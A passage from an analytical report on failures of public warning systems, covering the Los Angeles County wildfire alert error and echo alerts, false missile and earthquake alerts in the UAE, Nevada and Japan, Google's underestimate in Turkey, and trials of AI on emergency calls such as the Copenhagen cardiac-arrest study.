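Staff cancelled the alert after 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a corrected message about 20 minutes later. Hawaii's agency had taken 38 minutes to send its correction. Rozdilsky and Baldasaro (2025) compare the Los Angeles case with a false nuclear alert in Ontario in 2020, which a duty officer sent by mistake and the province took 108 minutes to correct. Los Angeles County was faster than both. Cancelling an alert should stop it from reaching more phones, but people who have already read it don't learn that it was false until the correction arrives.

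The next day the county asked the state's emergency agency to send the county's alerts. County staff still chose the area and the wording, and state staff sent the message once the county confirmed the details. The state used CodeRED, which Los Angeles County had stopped using a few weeks earlier. The county went back to Genasys on January 30, after the company tested its changes.

The main safeguard is a prompt that now warns the user when an alert is about to go to the whole county. County-wide alerts are rare, so staff should see the prompt seldom enough to take it seriously. It would have caught the January error, provided that it checks the message as it will be sent to the gateway and not the area shown on the user's screen, which was correct.

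The prompt would not catch an alert sent to too few people. Genasys says it has also strengthened "cross-channel validation", which compares the areas that different channels are about to alert. This may be the better protection. By the company's account, the Kenneth Fire alert had the right area on every other channel, so the software already had a correct copy to compare with the faulty one.

### Network fault or software fault

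Genasys has given several accounts of the cause. Firehouse's *Did L.A. County's New Emergency Alert System Hurt Response?* reports that the company told customers the error lay in version two of its software. It told the county that it had traced the problem to version two's user interface. In March, Danforth said the company had never been able to reproduce the error: "Is it our software? I don't know." In May, after the congressional report came out, the company said, "This wasn't a software failure". It blamed an intermittent network problem, which it said had interrupted the transfer of data to IPAWS while the fires were straining networks across the county.

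A network fault may well have triggered the error, and an intermittent one would explain why engineers could not reproduce it later. Whatever interrupted the transfer, the software also failed, because Genasys ALERT responded to incomplete data by sending an alert that looked complete to the wrong people. Fires damage power lines and overload networks, so a program for sending wildfire warnings has to handle dropped connections.

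The network explanation also comes from the company alone. The congressional report attributes it to Genasys and suggests that the McChrystal Group, a consulting firm reviewing the county's response to the fires, might look into it. KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* (2025) found that the firm's 130-page report did not mention the false alert. One county official told the station that the review covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires. The county's official reply was that the congressional report had already dealt with the matter, although that report had left the question of the cause to the firm's review.

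Kofsky (2025), in *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion*, reports an earlier problem with targeting. On January 7, within hours of the first fire, a county employee complained to Genasys that when staff selected several zones, the software sent the alert to only one. Staff worked around this by sending a separate alert for each zone. On January 8, a Genasys representative wrote that the company had found "an underlying issue requiring further investigation". The county later told Congress that it had issued dozens of alerts that month "without incident", which is hard to reconcile with these emails.

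In both faults, the software used a different area from the one staff had selected. The faults appeared two days apart, one making an alert too narrow and the other too wide. It is not known whether they had the same origin.

Genasys complains that its critics ignore how much faster the software made evacuations. It says the average time between a request from the field and the alert fell from 40 to 60 minutes in earlier large fires to six minutes in January, which "likely saved hundreds of lives". The gain in speed may be real, but the figures may not be comparable. In March a Genasys executive gave shareholders a similar average, five and a half minutes, for the time between the county sending an alert and its arrival on phones. If the six minutes is the same measurement, it leaves out the time that staff spent receiving the request and preparing the message, and the comparison with 40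 to 60 minutes is unfair. The average also gives no information about alerts that officials sent hours late, as they did for part of Altadena in the Eaton Fire that week.

The county makes a more modest case for the software. Before it had zone maps, staff drew each target area by hand and moved files between several systems to get it into an alert, a method the county describes as "highly subjective, time-consuming, and prone to errors". Ready-made zones can also contain errors. Inyo County, California, had to adjust some of its Genasys zones because a boundary ran down a main street, and officials there would never evacuate only one side. But a county can correct its zones before an emergency, when staff have more time than they would if they were drawing an area by hand during a fire. The January failure is a reason to change how the software handles a missing area. Going back to manual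 drawing would mean giving up the zones, which did not cause the failure.

### What a test with a broken connection could have revealed

Los Angeles County brought the Genasys software into use quickly. It sent its first test alert on November 18, 2024, and its first real one three weeks later, on December 9. Riverside, Inyo and Monterey counties each spent about a year on testing and training before they switched. Riverside sent its real alerts through its old system and then simulated each one in Genasys. When Los Angeles County previously changed suppliers, in 2017, its emergency director asked for a five-month overlap.

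More weeks of the same testing might not have found this fault, although Monterey's long trial did expose its blocked alert. An exercise like Riverside's mostly shows what happens when everything else is working, and Genasys could not reproduce the January error even when it knew what to look for.

A more promising test would have deliberately cut the network connection while an alert was being sent. Nobody has established the cause of the fault, so it is uncertain whether this test would have exposed it. Counties can send practice alerts to a test server without alarming anyone. A tester could draw a small area, press send and cut the connection partway through, then repeat this with the cut a fraction of a second earlier or later each time. After each attempt, the tester would compare the area that reached the server with the area on the screen. If Genasys is right about the network, some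 attempts should have produced an alert with its text intact but its area missing.

A tester would need many attempts to find the fault. If, hypothetically, one interrupted transmission in 100 lost the shape but kept the text, 20 attempts would have only an 18% chance of revealing the fault. Raising the chance to 95% would take 300 attempts, which would be impractical by hand but easy with a script.

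A simpler test, which does not depend on the network theory, is to delete the shape from a finished alert, submit the alert to the test server and watch what the software does. If the software sends the alert to the whole county without a warning, it has an unsafe default, which engineers can fix without knowing every way a shape might get lost. Neither test was a condition of selling the software, and FEMA had still not finished the certification programme for alerting products that Congress had called for five years earlier.

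### The echo alerts

Phones in the county kept sounding after the false alert, in some cases for days. Some people received the Kenneth Fire message again, and others received different alerts that were no longer active. County staff were puzzled too. "We didn't send anything out. Promise", one coordinator texted a colleague on January 10. The county checked its own software and an independent feed of alerts run by public broadcasters, found no active alerts, and ended up emailing a general mailbox at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the phone carriers. Some of the repeated messages had come from other alerting authorities, which suggested that the "echoes", as the county called them, were a separate problem from the lost target area.

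In a statement that day, Los Angeles County (2025) blamed the phone networks and said fire damage to cell towers was probably responsible. By April, federal officials had told the county that towers had lost power, that their control software had stored old messages, and that the towers sent those messages when the power returned. In May, the congressional report found that downed towers had not caused the duplicates. It attributed them to overloaded networks, long-lasting alerts and the lack of unique message identifiers.

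The FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026) explains that carriers may broadcast an alert many times so that it also reaches people who switch on a phone or drive into the area. Each phone is supposed to use the message's identification number to recognise and suppress repeats. But carriers assign their own numbers, so a phone that roams from one carrier to another treats the same alert as new. One carrier also uses different numbers on each generation of its network, so its customers can receive a duplicate when their phones switch between, for example, 4G and 5G. The FCC calls this "a potential source" of some of the Los Angeles duplicates.

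According to the FCC, one large carrier repeats every alert each minute for as long as it is active, while others send it once or a few times. A long alert on the first network therefore creates many more chances for a duplicate. When an alert lasts the full 24 hours, the phone and the network can also calculate different ages for the same message, and the phone may delete its record of the alert while the network is still broadcasting it. The FCC links this problem to duplicates in Kansas three days before the Kenneth Fire.

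The newer explanation is better supported than the county's, but it may not be complete. Mismatched numbers explain why a phone would show the same message twice, but not why any network was still sending the Kenneth Fire alert after the county had cancelled it. Overloaded networks might have delayed the cancellation, or some stored messages might have gone out late, as the county was first told. The towers could also have contributed indirectly, since a phone that loses its usual tower may switch to another network and receive the alert with a different number.

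In June 2026 the FCC proposed that every wireless alert carry one universal identifier on all networks. It also asked whether all carriers should repeat alerts at least once a minute. More repetition would help people whose phones missed the first broadcast, but if it came before the common identifier, it would probably produce more echoes.

### The missile alerts in the United Arab Emirates

On June 26, 2026, the interior ministry of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) sent phones a warning of a "potential missile threat", then told people minutes later to disregard it. Iran had attacked the country after war broke out in late February. AP's *Missile alert goes off in Dubai* (2026) notes that the United States and Iran had reached an interim ceasefire only the week before the alert, so residents had good reason to take it seriously.

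*False emergency alerts in UAE traced to technical malfunction* (Lacsina) reports that the national emergency authority apologised and blamed a technical malfunction in the early warning system. In its statement, which Aletihad's *NCEMA announces handling of unintended malfunction in early warning system* (2026) also carried, the authority did not identify the part that had failed or say whether anyone had approved the message. A check on the target area would probably not have stopped the Emirati alert, because it warned of an attack that was not happening, whereas the Los Angeles alert described a real fire but reached the wrong people. Other countries cannot tell from the word "malfunction" what to test for in their own systems.

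The UAE corrected its error faster than Los Angeles County did, and it soon needed the public to trust its alerts again. On August 18, residents received another phone alert about missiles, which told them to shelter in the nearest secure building. *UAE issues alert warning of potential missile threats* (Euronews, 2026) reports that this time the defence ministry confirmed it had detected missiles heading for the country.

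## Automatic earthquake alerts that failed: Turkey in 2023 and Nevada in 2025

Earthquake alerts go out without human approval, unlike the Los Angeles County alert that an employee approved and that went to the wrong people. Sensors detect the first ground movement, software estimates where the earthquake is and how large it will be, and phones sound a few seconds later. In February 2023, Google's system sent its strongest warning to only 469 phones during an earthquake that devastated south-east Turkey. In December 2025, the US government's system sent people in Nevada and northern California an alert to take cover from an earthquake that had not happened.

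### From the first wave to the alert

When a fault starts to slip, it sends out two main kinds of wave: fast primary waves (P waves), which usually do little damage, and slower secondary waves (S waves), which bring the strong shaking. In an interview for Simon's *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela* (2026), Mostafa Mousavi, a Harvard seismologist who helped build Google's system, says S waves travel at 3 to 3.5 km a second. Data travel far faster than either wave, so a computer that recognises the P waves near the source can warn people further away before the S waves arrive. In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), Mousavi stresses that this method does not predict earthquakes, because it works only once one has begun.

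The software works out where the earthquake started by comparing when the P waves reached different sensors. It uses the early readings to estimate the magnitude, which is the earthquake's overall size. From the magnitude and location it predicts the intensity, or how hard the ground will shake at each place. On the Modified Mercalli scale, an intensity of 3 is weak, 4 is light and 5 is moderate. Phones receive an alert wherever the prediction passes a threshold. The State of California's *Earthquake Warning California* gives the state's thresholds as magnitude 4.5 and intensity 3 for its MyShake app, and magnitude 5.0 and intensity 4 for Wireless Emergency Alerts.

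Magnitude is the hardest of these to estimate quickly. A large earthquake grows as the break spreads along the fault, so its final size cannot be measured in the first seconds. Waiting improves the estimate but reduces the warning time by the same amount.

A false alarm in the Chinese province of Sichuan in August 2026 shows how fast an estimate can change. A private laboratory, the Institute of Care-life, announced a magnitude of 7.7 five seconds after an earthquake began. Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) reports that the estimate fell to 6.4 one second later and to 3.7 a second after that. The official figure was 4.7. Waiting two more seconds would have prevented the panic, and the S waves would have travelled only about 7 km further in that time. But in a real magnitude 7.7 earthquake, people within those 7 km would be among those who most needed the warning.

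### Why there is no time for approval

California's system took about 4.5 seconds to detect and process an earthquake in Los Angeles in August 2024, and one more second to deliver the first alerts, according to the *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026) from Cal OES, the state's emergency agency. The table below combines that 5.5-second total with an assumed S-wave speed of 3.5 km a second, and adds a hypothetical official who checks the alert before it goes out.

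| Distance from the earthquake | Warning with no review | With a 10-second review | With a 30-second review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | almost none | too late | too late |
| 50 km | 9 seconds | too late | too late |
| 100 km | 23 seconds | 13 seconds | too late |
| 150 km | 37 seconds | 27 seconds | 7 seconds |

Even a ten-second check would leave everyone within about 54 km, where the shaking is usually worst, without a warning. The official would also be unlikely to learn anything in ten seconds that the software did not already have. A human veto with a countdown would cause the same delay. In the 2 minutes and 47 seconds that Los Angeles County's staff took to cancel their false alert, S waves would travel almost 600 km.

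Engineers have to make all the judgements in advance, when they choose the alert thresholds, decide which readings the software should reject and test the result.

### Android phones as sensors

National warning systems use dedicated seismometers, which are expensive, and Simon counts only seven countries with a government system that can alert the public. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses phones instead. Every smartphone has an accelerometer, which detects which way up the screen is and can also detect an earthquake. According to Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, a phone that is plugged in and lying still checks for sudden changes in movement. When it detects one, it sends the readings and its approximate location to Google's servers, which check whether the readings from many phones fit the pattern of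 an earthquake.

Shaking detected by one phone isn't enough to identify an earthquake, since somebody may have bumped the table. Thunder is harder to rule out because it can shake many phones over a wide area. But sound travels through air at about a tenth of the speed of S waves, so thunder shakes the phones in a different order than an earthquake does.

The system sends two kinds of alert once it estimates a magnitude above 4.5. "Be Aware" goes to places where it predicts weak or light shaking, and looks like any other notification. "Take Action" goes to places where it predicts at least moderate shaking. It fills the screen, makes a loud noise and overrides Do Not Disturb, so it is the only one of the two likely to wake people at night.

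### The magnitude that stayed below 5

The first earthquake struck Turkey at 4:17 a.m. on February 6, 2023, with a magnitude of 7.8. Google's system estimated the magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. An earthquake of 7.8 releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as one of 4.9. Because its estimate was so low, the system predicted strong shaking over only a very small area. It sent 469 "Take Action" alerts, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, although ten million people within 98 miles could have received one, with up to 35 seconds of warning. Another half a million people got a "Be Aware" alert, which could not override a phone's Do Not Disturb setting.

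A second large earthquake hit the region later that day. The system underestimated that one too, and sent 8,158 "Take Action" alerts and just under four million quieter ones. The two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people, many of them asleep in buildings that collapsed. Nobody knows how many would have got out with half a minute's notice, and those nearest the fault would have had much less.

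Google researchers blamed the failure on "limitations to the detection algorithms", a phrase the BBC quotes from *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, *Science*, July 2025). They changed the algorithm and ran it again on the first earthquake, and it produced 10 million "Take Action" alerts and 67 million "Be Aware" alerts. If the re-run used only what the phones had recorded that night, the phones had captured enough information and the fault was in the software.

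Google told the BBC that every early warning system struggles to tune its algorithms for large earthquakes, and low first estimates are normal. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (2026) reports that when a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino, California, in December 2024, the American system's first estimate, made 15 seconds after the start, was 5.6. In Turkey, however, Google's estimate stayed too low while the earthquake grew, and the comparison with other systems does not excuse that.

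### A re-run and a fresh test

A successful re-run on the earthquake that exposed the fault is weak evidence that the repair works. The engineers already knew the right answer and could keep adjusting the program until it gave that answer. If each revised version had a 10% chance of matching the earthquake by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 versions matched would be 88%. The re-run also doesn't show whether a program that now raises its estimates more readily will overstate small earthquakes elsewhere.

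Replaying the 2023 recordings also cannot show how alerts would have affected the phones' measurements. Most phones stayed silent in 2023, so they lay still and kept measuring. If 77 million phones had sounded, many people would have picked them up, and a phone measures shaking poorly when someone is holding it. Mousavi and colleagues suspect this happened in a later earthquake, when their system underestimated an aftershock two minutes after a mass alert.

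That later earthquake, of magnitude 6.2, struck under the Sea of Marmara, west of Istanbul, in April 2025. The phones detected it in just over five seconds, and the system's magnitude estimate rose from 4.83 to 6.04 within 12 seconds. The system alerted more than 16 million users. Mousavi and colleagues calculate that 90% of the people who felt the earthquake lived where a correct alert would have arrived in time, with a median of 56 seconds to spare.

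These good results are for "Be Aware" alerts. About 8 million people experienced at least moderate shaking and should have received "Take Action". Only about 117,000 of them were in the area that "Take Action" covered, and it came 7 to 18 seconds after moderate shaking had reached them. Mousavi and colleagues attribute this to the final magnitude estimate, which was 0.16 too low and made the predicted area of moderate shaking too small. They write that judging the system mainly by its "Be Aware" alerts "obscures critical performance gaps", and that most of those alerts would not have woken people at night.

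The final estimate for the April earthquake had a fairly small error of 0.16, but the stronger alert still failed almost everyone it was meant for. By comparison, *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025), Google's own account of the system, presents as progress a fall in the median error of the system's first estimate from 0.50 to 0.25. The same account says that people who felt moderate to strong shaking in the April earthquake had a few seconds to 20 seconds of warning. Given the later analysis, this can be true almost only of those who received the quieter alert.

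### Testing for an earthquake that comes once in two thousand

The median error is also a poor guide to large earthquakes because they are so rare. As a rule of thumb, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each whole step in magnitude. Android alerts begin at magnitude 4.5, which is 3.3 steps below 7.8, so about one in 2,000 earthquakes above the threshold would reach 7.8. By July 2025 the system had sent alerts for just over 2,000 earthquakes. An algorithm could do well on nearly all of them and fail on the deadliest one without changing the median error.

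Before the next disaster, engineers can tune a program on recordings of some large earthquakes and test it on others set aside for that purpose. Google has few such recordings from phones, because it only began sending phone-based alerts in 2021, but software can convert decades of seismometer recordings into what a crowd of phones would have recorded. The team behind MyShake, which also experimented with phones as sensors, built a similar simulator. *Towards Global Earthquake Early Warning with the MyShake Smartphone Seismic Network* (2019) describes using it to estimate warning times and location errors in several regions that had suffered major earthquakes. Simulation depends on guesses about how phones and people behave, but it can at least show whether a program's magnitude estimate stays at 4.9 during a large earthquake.

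In June 2026, two earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck Venezuela and killed more than 2,000 people. The Android system sent 11.4 million alerts, of which 1.4 million, or 12%, were "Take Action" alerts. The share was about 0.1% in the first Turkish earthquake, so the estimate clearly did not stay as low this time. Videos show people running outside, in some cases 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking. Mousavi regards the videos as some of the most robust evidence that the system worked, and they do show that some people got a useful warning. But people who received no alert had no such response to film. Simon says the system saved "perhaps several hundred" lives but gives no method for the figure, and neither Simon nor Harvard EPS says how many people in Venezuela should have received a "Take Action" alert but did not.

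### More than two years before disclosure

In 2023 BBC reporters spent months looking in the earthquake zone for anyone who had received a "Take Action" alert before the shaking, and found nobody. They had hoped to show how well the technology worked. Google told them that year, after an investigation, that the system had "performed well". The real numbers came out in July 2025, 29 months after the earthquakes. Elizabeth Reddy, who teaches at the Colorado School of Mines, told the BBC, "I'm really frustrated that it took so long."

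Millions of people notice a false alarm because nothing happens, but missed alerts leave no record on the phones that should have received them, so only the operator knows how many there were. During those 29 months, anyone else who relied on the Android system, including governments deciding whether to pay for seismometers, had a misleading account of how it had performed in its hardest test.

Google says its system supplements national ones and does not replace them, but most of the 98 countries where it operates have no national public system. *What to know about earthquake early warning systems* (Boone and Rodriguez, Associated Press, 2026) names Venezuela as one such country. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, asked whether some places might decide "that Google's doing it, so we don't have to". A government that did so would depend on a vendor without having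 a contract, and because it pays nothing, it would have little power to demand test results or advance notice of a shutdown.

The worry is reasonable, but the BBC's report gives no example of a country that has made this choice. Nevada is still planning a proper seismic network, even though Google extended its phone-based alerts in 2025 to all of the United States except the three West Coast states that already had a public system. In a country that would never have built such a network, an unreliable free warning is better than none, provided people know that they may be in danger even if they get no alert.

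### The earthquake that never happened

The US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that monitors earthquakes, runs ShakeAlert, the West Coast warning system. ShakeAlert has nearly 1,700 stations in California, Oregon and Washington, and also takes readings from Nevada because people in California can feel Nevada earthquakes. Shortly after 8 a.m. on December 4, 2025, it issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. The automatic summary from ShakeAlert (2025) predicted moderate shaking in Carson City about 7 seconds after the message, and light shaking in Reno after 12 seconds and South Lake Tahoe after 15. People as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, some 180 miles from the supposed source, received phone alerts telling them to drop, cover and hold on. At least one television station reported the earthquake as news.

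The scientists on duty could act only after the alert had gone out. Yaareb Altaweel, a USGS geophysicist, said in a Reuters report carried by Aletihad that the seismologist on duty had corrected exaggerated magnitudes and depths before. Altaweel knew of no earlier false alert like this one. The event stayed in public data feeds for several minutes before staff deleted it, according to The Watchers (2025). Staff also posted a cancellation on X, which 2 News Nevada (2025) reproduced. By then, people in Carson City had known for minutes that no shaking was coming, but the cancellation was still useful for telling broadcasters, utilities and emergency crews to stand down.

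For most people, a false earthquake alert means a few frightening seconds under a table, so under the cost-loss rule the system should warn even when an earthquake is far from certain. In Google's surveys, which cover only people who choose to answer, 79% of those who received an alert and felt nothing still found it very helpful. But Mousavi and colleagues found that people who felt no shaking in April 2025 were more likely than others to say they would trust the next alert less. False alerts will also do more harm as more machines act on them automatically. A false alert that opens firehouse doors does little harm, but California wants to fund trials in which an alert prompts air traffic control to ground aircraft.

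### Five stations and three causes

ShakeAlert requires consistent readings from several stations, so a single faulty sensor cannot set it off. On December 4 it received false readings from five stations. *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), a preliminary USGS analysis, attributes three of them to malfunctioning communications between Reno and the processing centres. The fourth station had a broken seismometer, and the fifth, in a town, picked up local noise. USGS calls the software's safeguards against such signals "insufficient in this case".

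*After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) had included part of this explanation in December. Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said that a faulty power system at one station had played a role. Angie Lux of the Berkeley Seismology Lab said that the malfunctioning station had caused data transmission problems, and that ShakeAlert should have discarded the bad data. The accounts are consistent if the power fault disrupted the route that the three stations used, but USGS does not mention the power supply.

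The shared route matters because agreement among sensors is only persuasive if they can go wrong separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that each station has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false reading in any given minute. If all five fail independently, the chance that they do so in the same minute is

(10⁻³)⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵

which would happen about once in 1.9 billion years. If one broken communications route produces the false readings at three stations, those three faults count as one. The chance becomes

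10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹

or about once in 1,900 years. That is a million times likelier, although the number of stations in apparent agreement is the same.

The real chance of a false alert was probably higher. USGS says noise often triggers urban stations, though rarely strongly enough to matter. If the chance of strong noise were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the interval would fall to about 190 years. A broken seismometer may also keep producing false readings until someone repairs or disconnects it. These figures also cover only one group of five stations, and the network contains a great many such groups. ShakeAlert began sending public alerts in October 2019, so its first wholly false one came after six years.

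One remedy is to count independent sources of evidence instead of stations. If the software had treated everything on the Reno route as a single report, it would have had three reports on December 4 instead of five. A real earthquake in a remote area with one communications route would then take longer to confirm, but a second route would avoid this delay. California is connecting many of its stations to a state microwave network partly for this reason.

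The software can also check for stations that should have detected an earthquake but did not. Seismometers elsewhere in the region recorded no earthquake on December 4. But when communications are failing, the processing centre may be unable to tell a station that detected no earthquake from one whose data are late, so this check is weakest during a fault like December's.

Waiting for more stations to confirm an earthquake would help with distant alerts. S waves take about 80 seconds to travel 180 miles, so ShakeAlert could have delayed the Bay Area warning by 20 seconds and still given people there most of a minute. Such a delay would suit only places where the software predicts weak shaking, and even there it is risky, because a large earthquake can spread along its fault towards a city far from where it started.

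Simply requiring many more stations before every alert would be a mistake, because waiting for their data could delay warnings too long. When a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck about 60 km from Carson City in December 2024, ShakeAlert sent its first message 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began, which gave the city only about two seconds of warning. The final message, which used data from 31 stations, came at 36.5 seconds (ShakeAlert, 2024).

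### Repairs, budgets and the next real earthquake

After the false alert, operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations. This removed the bad data but left fewer sensors in an area where earthquakes are common. In January 2026 USGS was still changing how the software recognises false readings. It had published its preliminary analysis 40 days after the error, a far better record than Google's. Five members of Congress had pressed it to explain what safeguards checked unusual readings before a public alert (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025).

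California's governor, Gavin Newsom, linked the false alert to the Trump administration's cuts at federal agencies. The Department of the Interior replied that the cause was "purely technical". The USGS analysis does not show that a staff shortage or unpaid bills led to the faults. In the long run, though, the two explanations are hard to separate, because neglected maintenance leads to technical faults. In California, about 30% of stations need maintenance each month, from a software update to a new cable or solar panel. The federal budget proposed for 2027 would cut ShakeAlert by $25.2 million. Congress had not decided on the cut by late November, according to KFI AM 640's *California Earthquake Alert System Faces Funding Cuts* (2026).

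On June 24, 2026, the system alerted more than a million people to a real earthquake in Mendocino County, California, according to CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people* (2026). Barmann (2026), in *Bay Area Wakes Up to Yet Another Earthquake Alert*, reports that the alert gave a magnitude of 6.0, while the preliminary figure was 5.6. The alert shows that the system still detects earthquakes, but finding out whether the new safeguards reject false ones would take a deliberate test. Engineers could feed the December recordings into the software, then try new combinations of broken links and noisy sensors.

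Cal OES says that about 70% of ShakeAlert's false and missed alerts come from the area around the Mendocino Triple Junction, where three plates of the Earth's crust meet off northern California and there are few sensors nearby. Robert de Groot of USGS told KQED, in *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*, that December's alert was the first "through and through false alert", but he was counting only alerts for earthquakes that never happened. He acknowledged that the system had sometimes alerted too many people about real ones.

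Nevada, where the false readings began, does not yet have public ShakeAlert coverage of its own. University of Nevada, Reno's *Nevada Seismological Laboratory and US Geological Survey planning ShakeAlert earthquake warning program* describes a $300,000 study of where to put new stations, after which the partners will ask Congress for money to build them. Northern and eastern Nevada have very few stations.

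### A software fault in Japan

More sensors and separate cables would not have prevented the false alarm in Japan on October 16, 2026. At 12:40 p.m. the Japan Meteorological Agency's automatic system warned much of the country about a magnitude 9.9 earthquake, larger than any ever recorded. The actual earthquake was magnitude 6.9, about 160 km deep and far away off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. The system had predicted shaking of 7, the top of Japan's intensity scale, but the strongest shaking recorded in the country was 1. AsiaOne's *When Japan's earthquake warning system cries wolf* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew the warning after eight minutes.

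The agency traced the error to two faults, according to News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert*. A programming defect let the software use two locations for the earthquake, instead of one, when calculating its magnitude and shaking. A mistake during a system update had also switched off the rule that excludes earthquakes far from the stations from the magnitude calculation. The agency finished the repairs by November 17.

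Every station's readings pass through the same calculation, so an error there affects all of them at once. A simple upper limit on magnitude would have caught this estimate, since the largest earthquake ever measured, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of 9.5. It would not have caught the same faults if they had produced a believable 8.5. A better safeguard is to replay old earthquakes through the software after every update, including distant and deep ones that should not trigger an alert.

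### Where machine learning comes in

Neither the Turkish failure nor the false alarm in Nevada came from what people now usually mean by AI. In ShakeAlert, two programs estimate an earthquake's size from seismometer readings, one treating the earthquake as a single point and the other as a fault with a length. A third program measures how far the ground has moved. Scientists wrote the programs' rules from the physics of earthquakes and past measurements. Mousavi describes the Android system similarly, as a method based on how waves spread and on the pattern of phones that react. Google's statement that the system is "constantly learning and improving" seems to mean that engineers revise it after each earthquake.

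MyShake is a partial exception because its developers trained an artificial neural network, a program that learns from examples, to recognise earthquakes with the phone's accelerometer. However, the app's alerts in California come from ShakeAlert, and the network had no part in the false alarm.

A learned model that replaced these programs would still have only a few seconds to work and would still be affected by broken cables. It might recognise communications faults better if its training data included enough of them. Large earthquakes would be harder, because a model that learns only from recordings would have thousands of small earthquakes to learn from and very few like the one in Turkey. A seismologist can instead use physical theory to write a rule for a magnitude 8 earthquake.

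## AI on emergency calls: Copenhagen, Seattle and New Orleans

Unlike an earthquake alert, an emergency call usually leaves time for a human check, because a trained call-taker is already talking to the person in trouble. AI can therefore assist the call-taker, and in some places it now answers callers by itself.

### What the software does during a call

A call-taker finds out where the caller is and what has happened, asks a set of scripted questions and gives the call an urgency code. A dispatcher, who may be the same person, then sends an ambulance, a fire engine or the police.

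Transcription software turns the conversation into text as it happens, so the call-taker can reread an address instead of asking for it again. Translation software lets the caller and the call-taker each use their own language without waiting for an interpreter. Both can drop a word, which could turn "he's not breathing" into "he's breathing". A mistake in the transcript also passes to any program that uses the transcript.

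Other tools prompt the call-taker. FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* describes CORA, a program used in a county north of Seattle that silently follows emergency calls and ticks off each detail the call-taker has collected. The most likely harm is that it wrongly ticks off a detail, such as the flat number, and the call-taker moves on without it. Priority scoring has more influence, because a model estimates how serious a case is and moves the call up or down the queue. The European Union classes such software as high-risk. A voice program can also take the whole call without a person.

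Carey (2026), in *Survey*, estimates that 42% of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The figure comes from 740 emergency communications professionals and is best read as an upper limit on actual use, because a centre whose staff have only watched a sales demonstration could count as evaluating. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. They broadly agreed that AI would never replace human public safety workers.

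AI has already begun to replace human call-takers on non-emergency calls. Lake County, Indiana, is short of staff and uses an AI call-taker named AVA, which handled more than 35,000 non-emergency calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). Non-emergency calls look like the safest place to start, but this relies on callers to choose the right number. Someone with chest pain may ring the non-emergency line because they don't want to make a fuss. If, hypothetically, one call in 500 were urgent, 35,000 calls would include 70 emergencies. The number of urgent calls AVA passed to a person, and how quickly it did so, is therefore more informative than the total it handled.

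### The Copenhagen trial

Cardiac arrest is a good test of whether AI can help on urgent calls. The heart stops pumping blood, and the chance of survival falls with every minute until someone starts chest compressions. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can talk the caller through giving compressions. The arrest is hard to recognise because people often gasp after their heart has stopped, and callers mistake the gasps for breathing.

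Corti, a Danish company, built a model that transcribes a call as it happens and estimates from the words whether the patient is in cardiac arrest. In a 2019 study of recorded Copenhagen calls, the model took a median of 44 seconds to recognise an arrest, compared with 54 for dispatchers. Beekman (2026) notes in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that the model also raised more false alarms than the dispatchers did.

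The same research group then tested the model on 169,049 live calls to Copenhagen's emergency number between September 2018 and the end of 2019 (Blomberg and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*). The model flagged 5,242 of the calls as suspected cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw an alert for about half of these, chosen at random. For the rest, the software recorded the flag but displayed nothing, so the researchers could see how dispatchers handled similar calls without alerts.

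| | Dispatcher saw the alert | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the model flagged | 2,581 | 2,661 |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Arrests the dispatcher missed | 22 | 32 |

The difference of 2.6 percentage points was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 points worse to 6.8 points better, so the trial neither showed that alerts help nor ruled out a useful benefit. The researchers would have needed about 1,700 confirmed cardiac arrests in each group, roughly five times as many as they had, for a good chance of detecting a true improvement of 2.6 points.

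The model alone nevertheless detected 85.0% of confirmed cardiac arrests, while dispatchers without alerts recognised 77.5%. But it also wrongly flagged 2.6% of the calls that did not involve a cardiac arrest, compared with 0.4% for dispatchers.

### Why an accurate model may not improve decisions

An alert can help only when the model detects an arrest that the dispatcher would have missed, so the gain from alerts cannot be predicted from the 7.5-point gap between 85.0% and 77.5%. On the calls the model flagged, dispatchers who saw no alert still recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so alerts could improve recognition only in the remaining 9.5%. The same calls were easy for both dispatchers and the model, such as those in which the caller said plainly that the patient was not breathing.

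Even there, most of the possible gain did not appear. In 22 cases the model correctly alerted the dispatcher to a cardiac arrest, but the dispatcher still did not recognise it. Some alerts may have come too late in the call, and others may have contradicted what the caller had just said. It is hard for a dispatcher to weigh an alert that gives no reason against a caller who insists that the patient is breathing.

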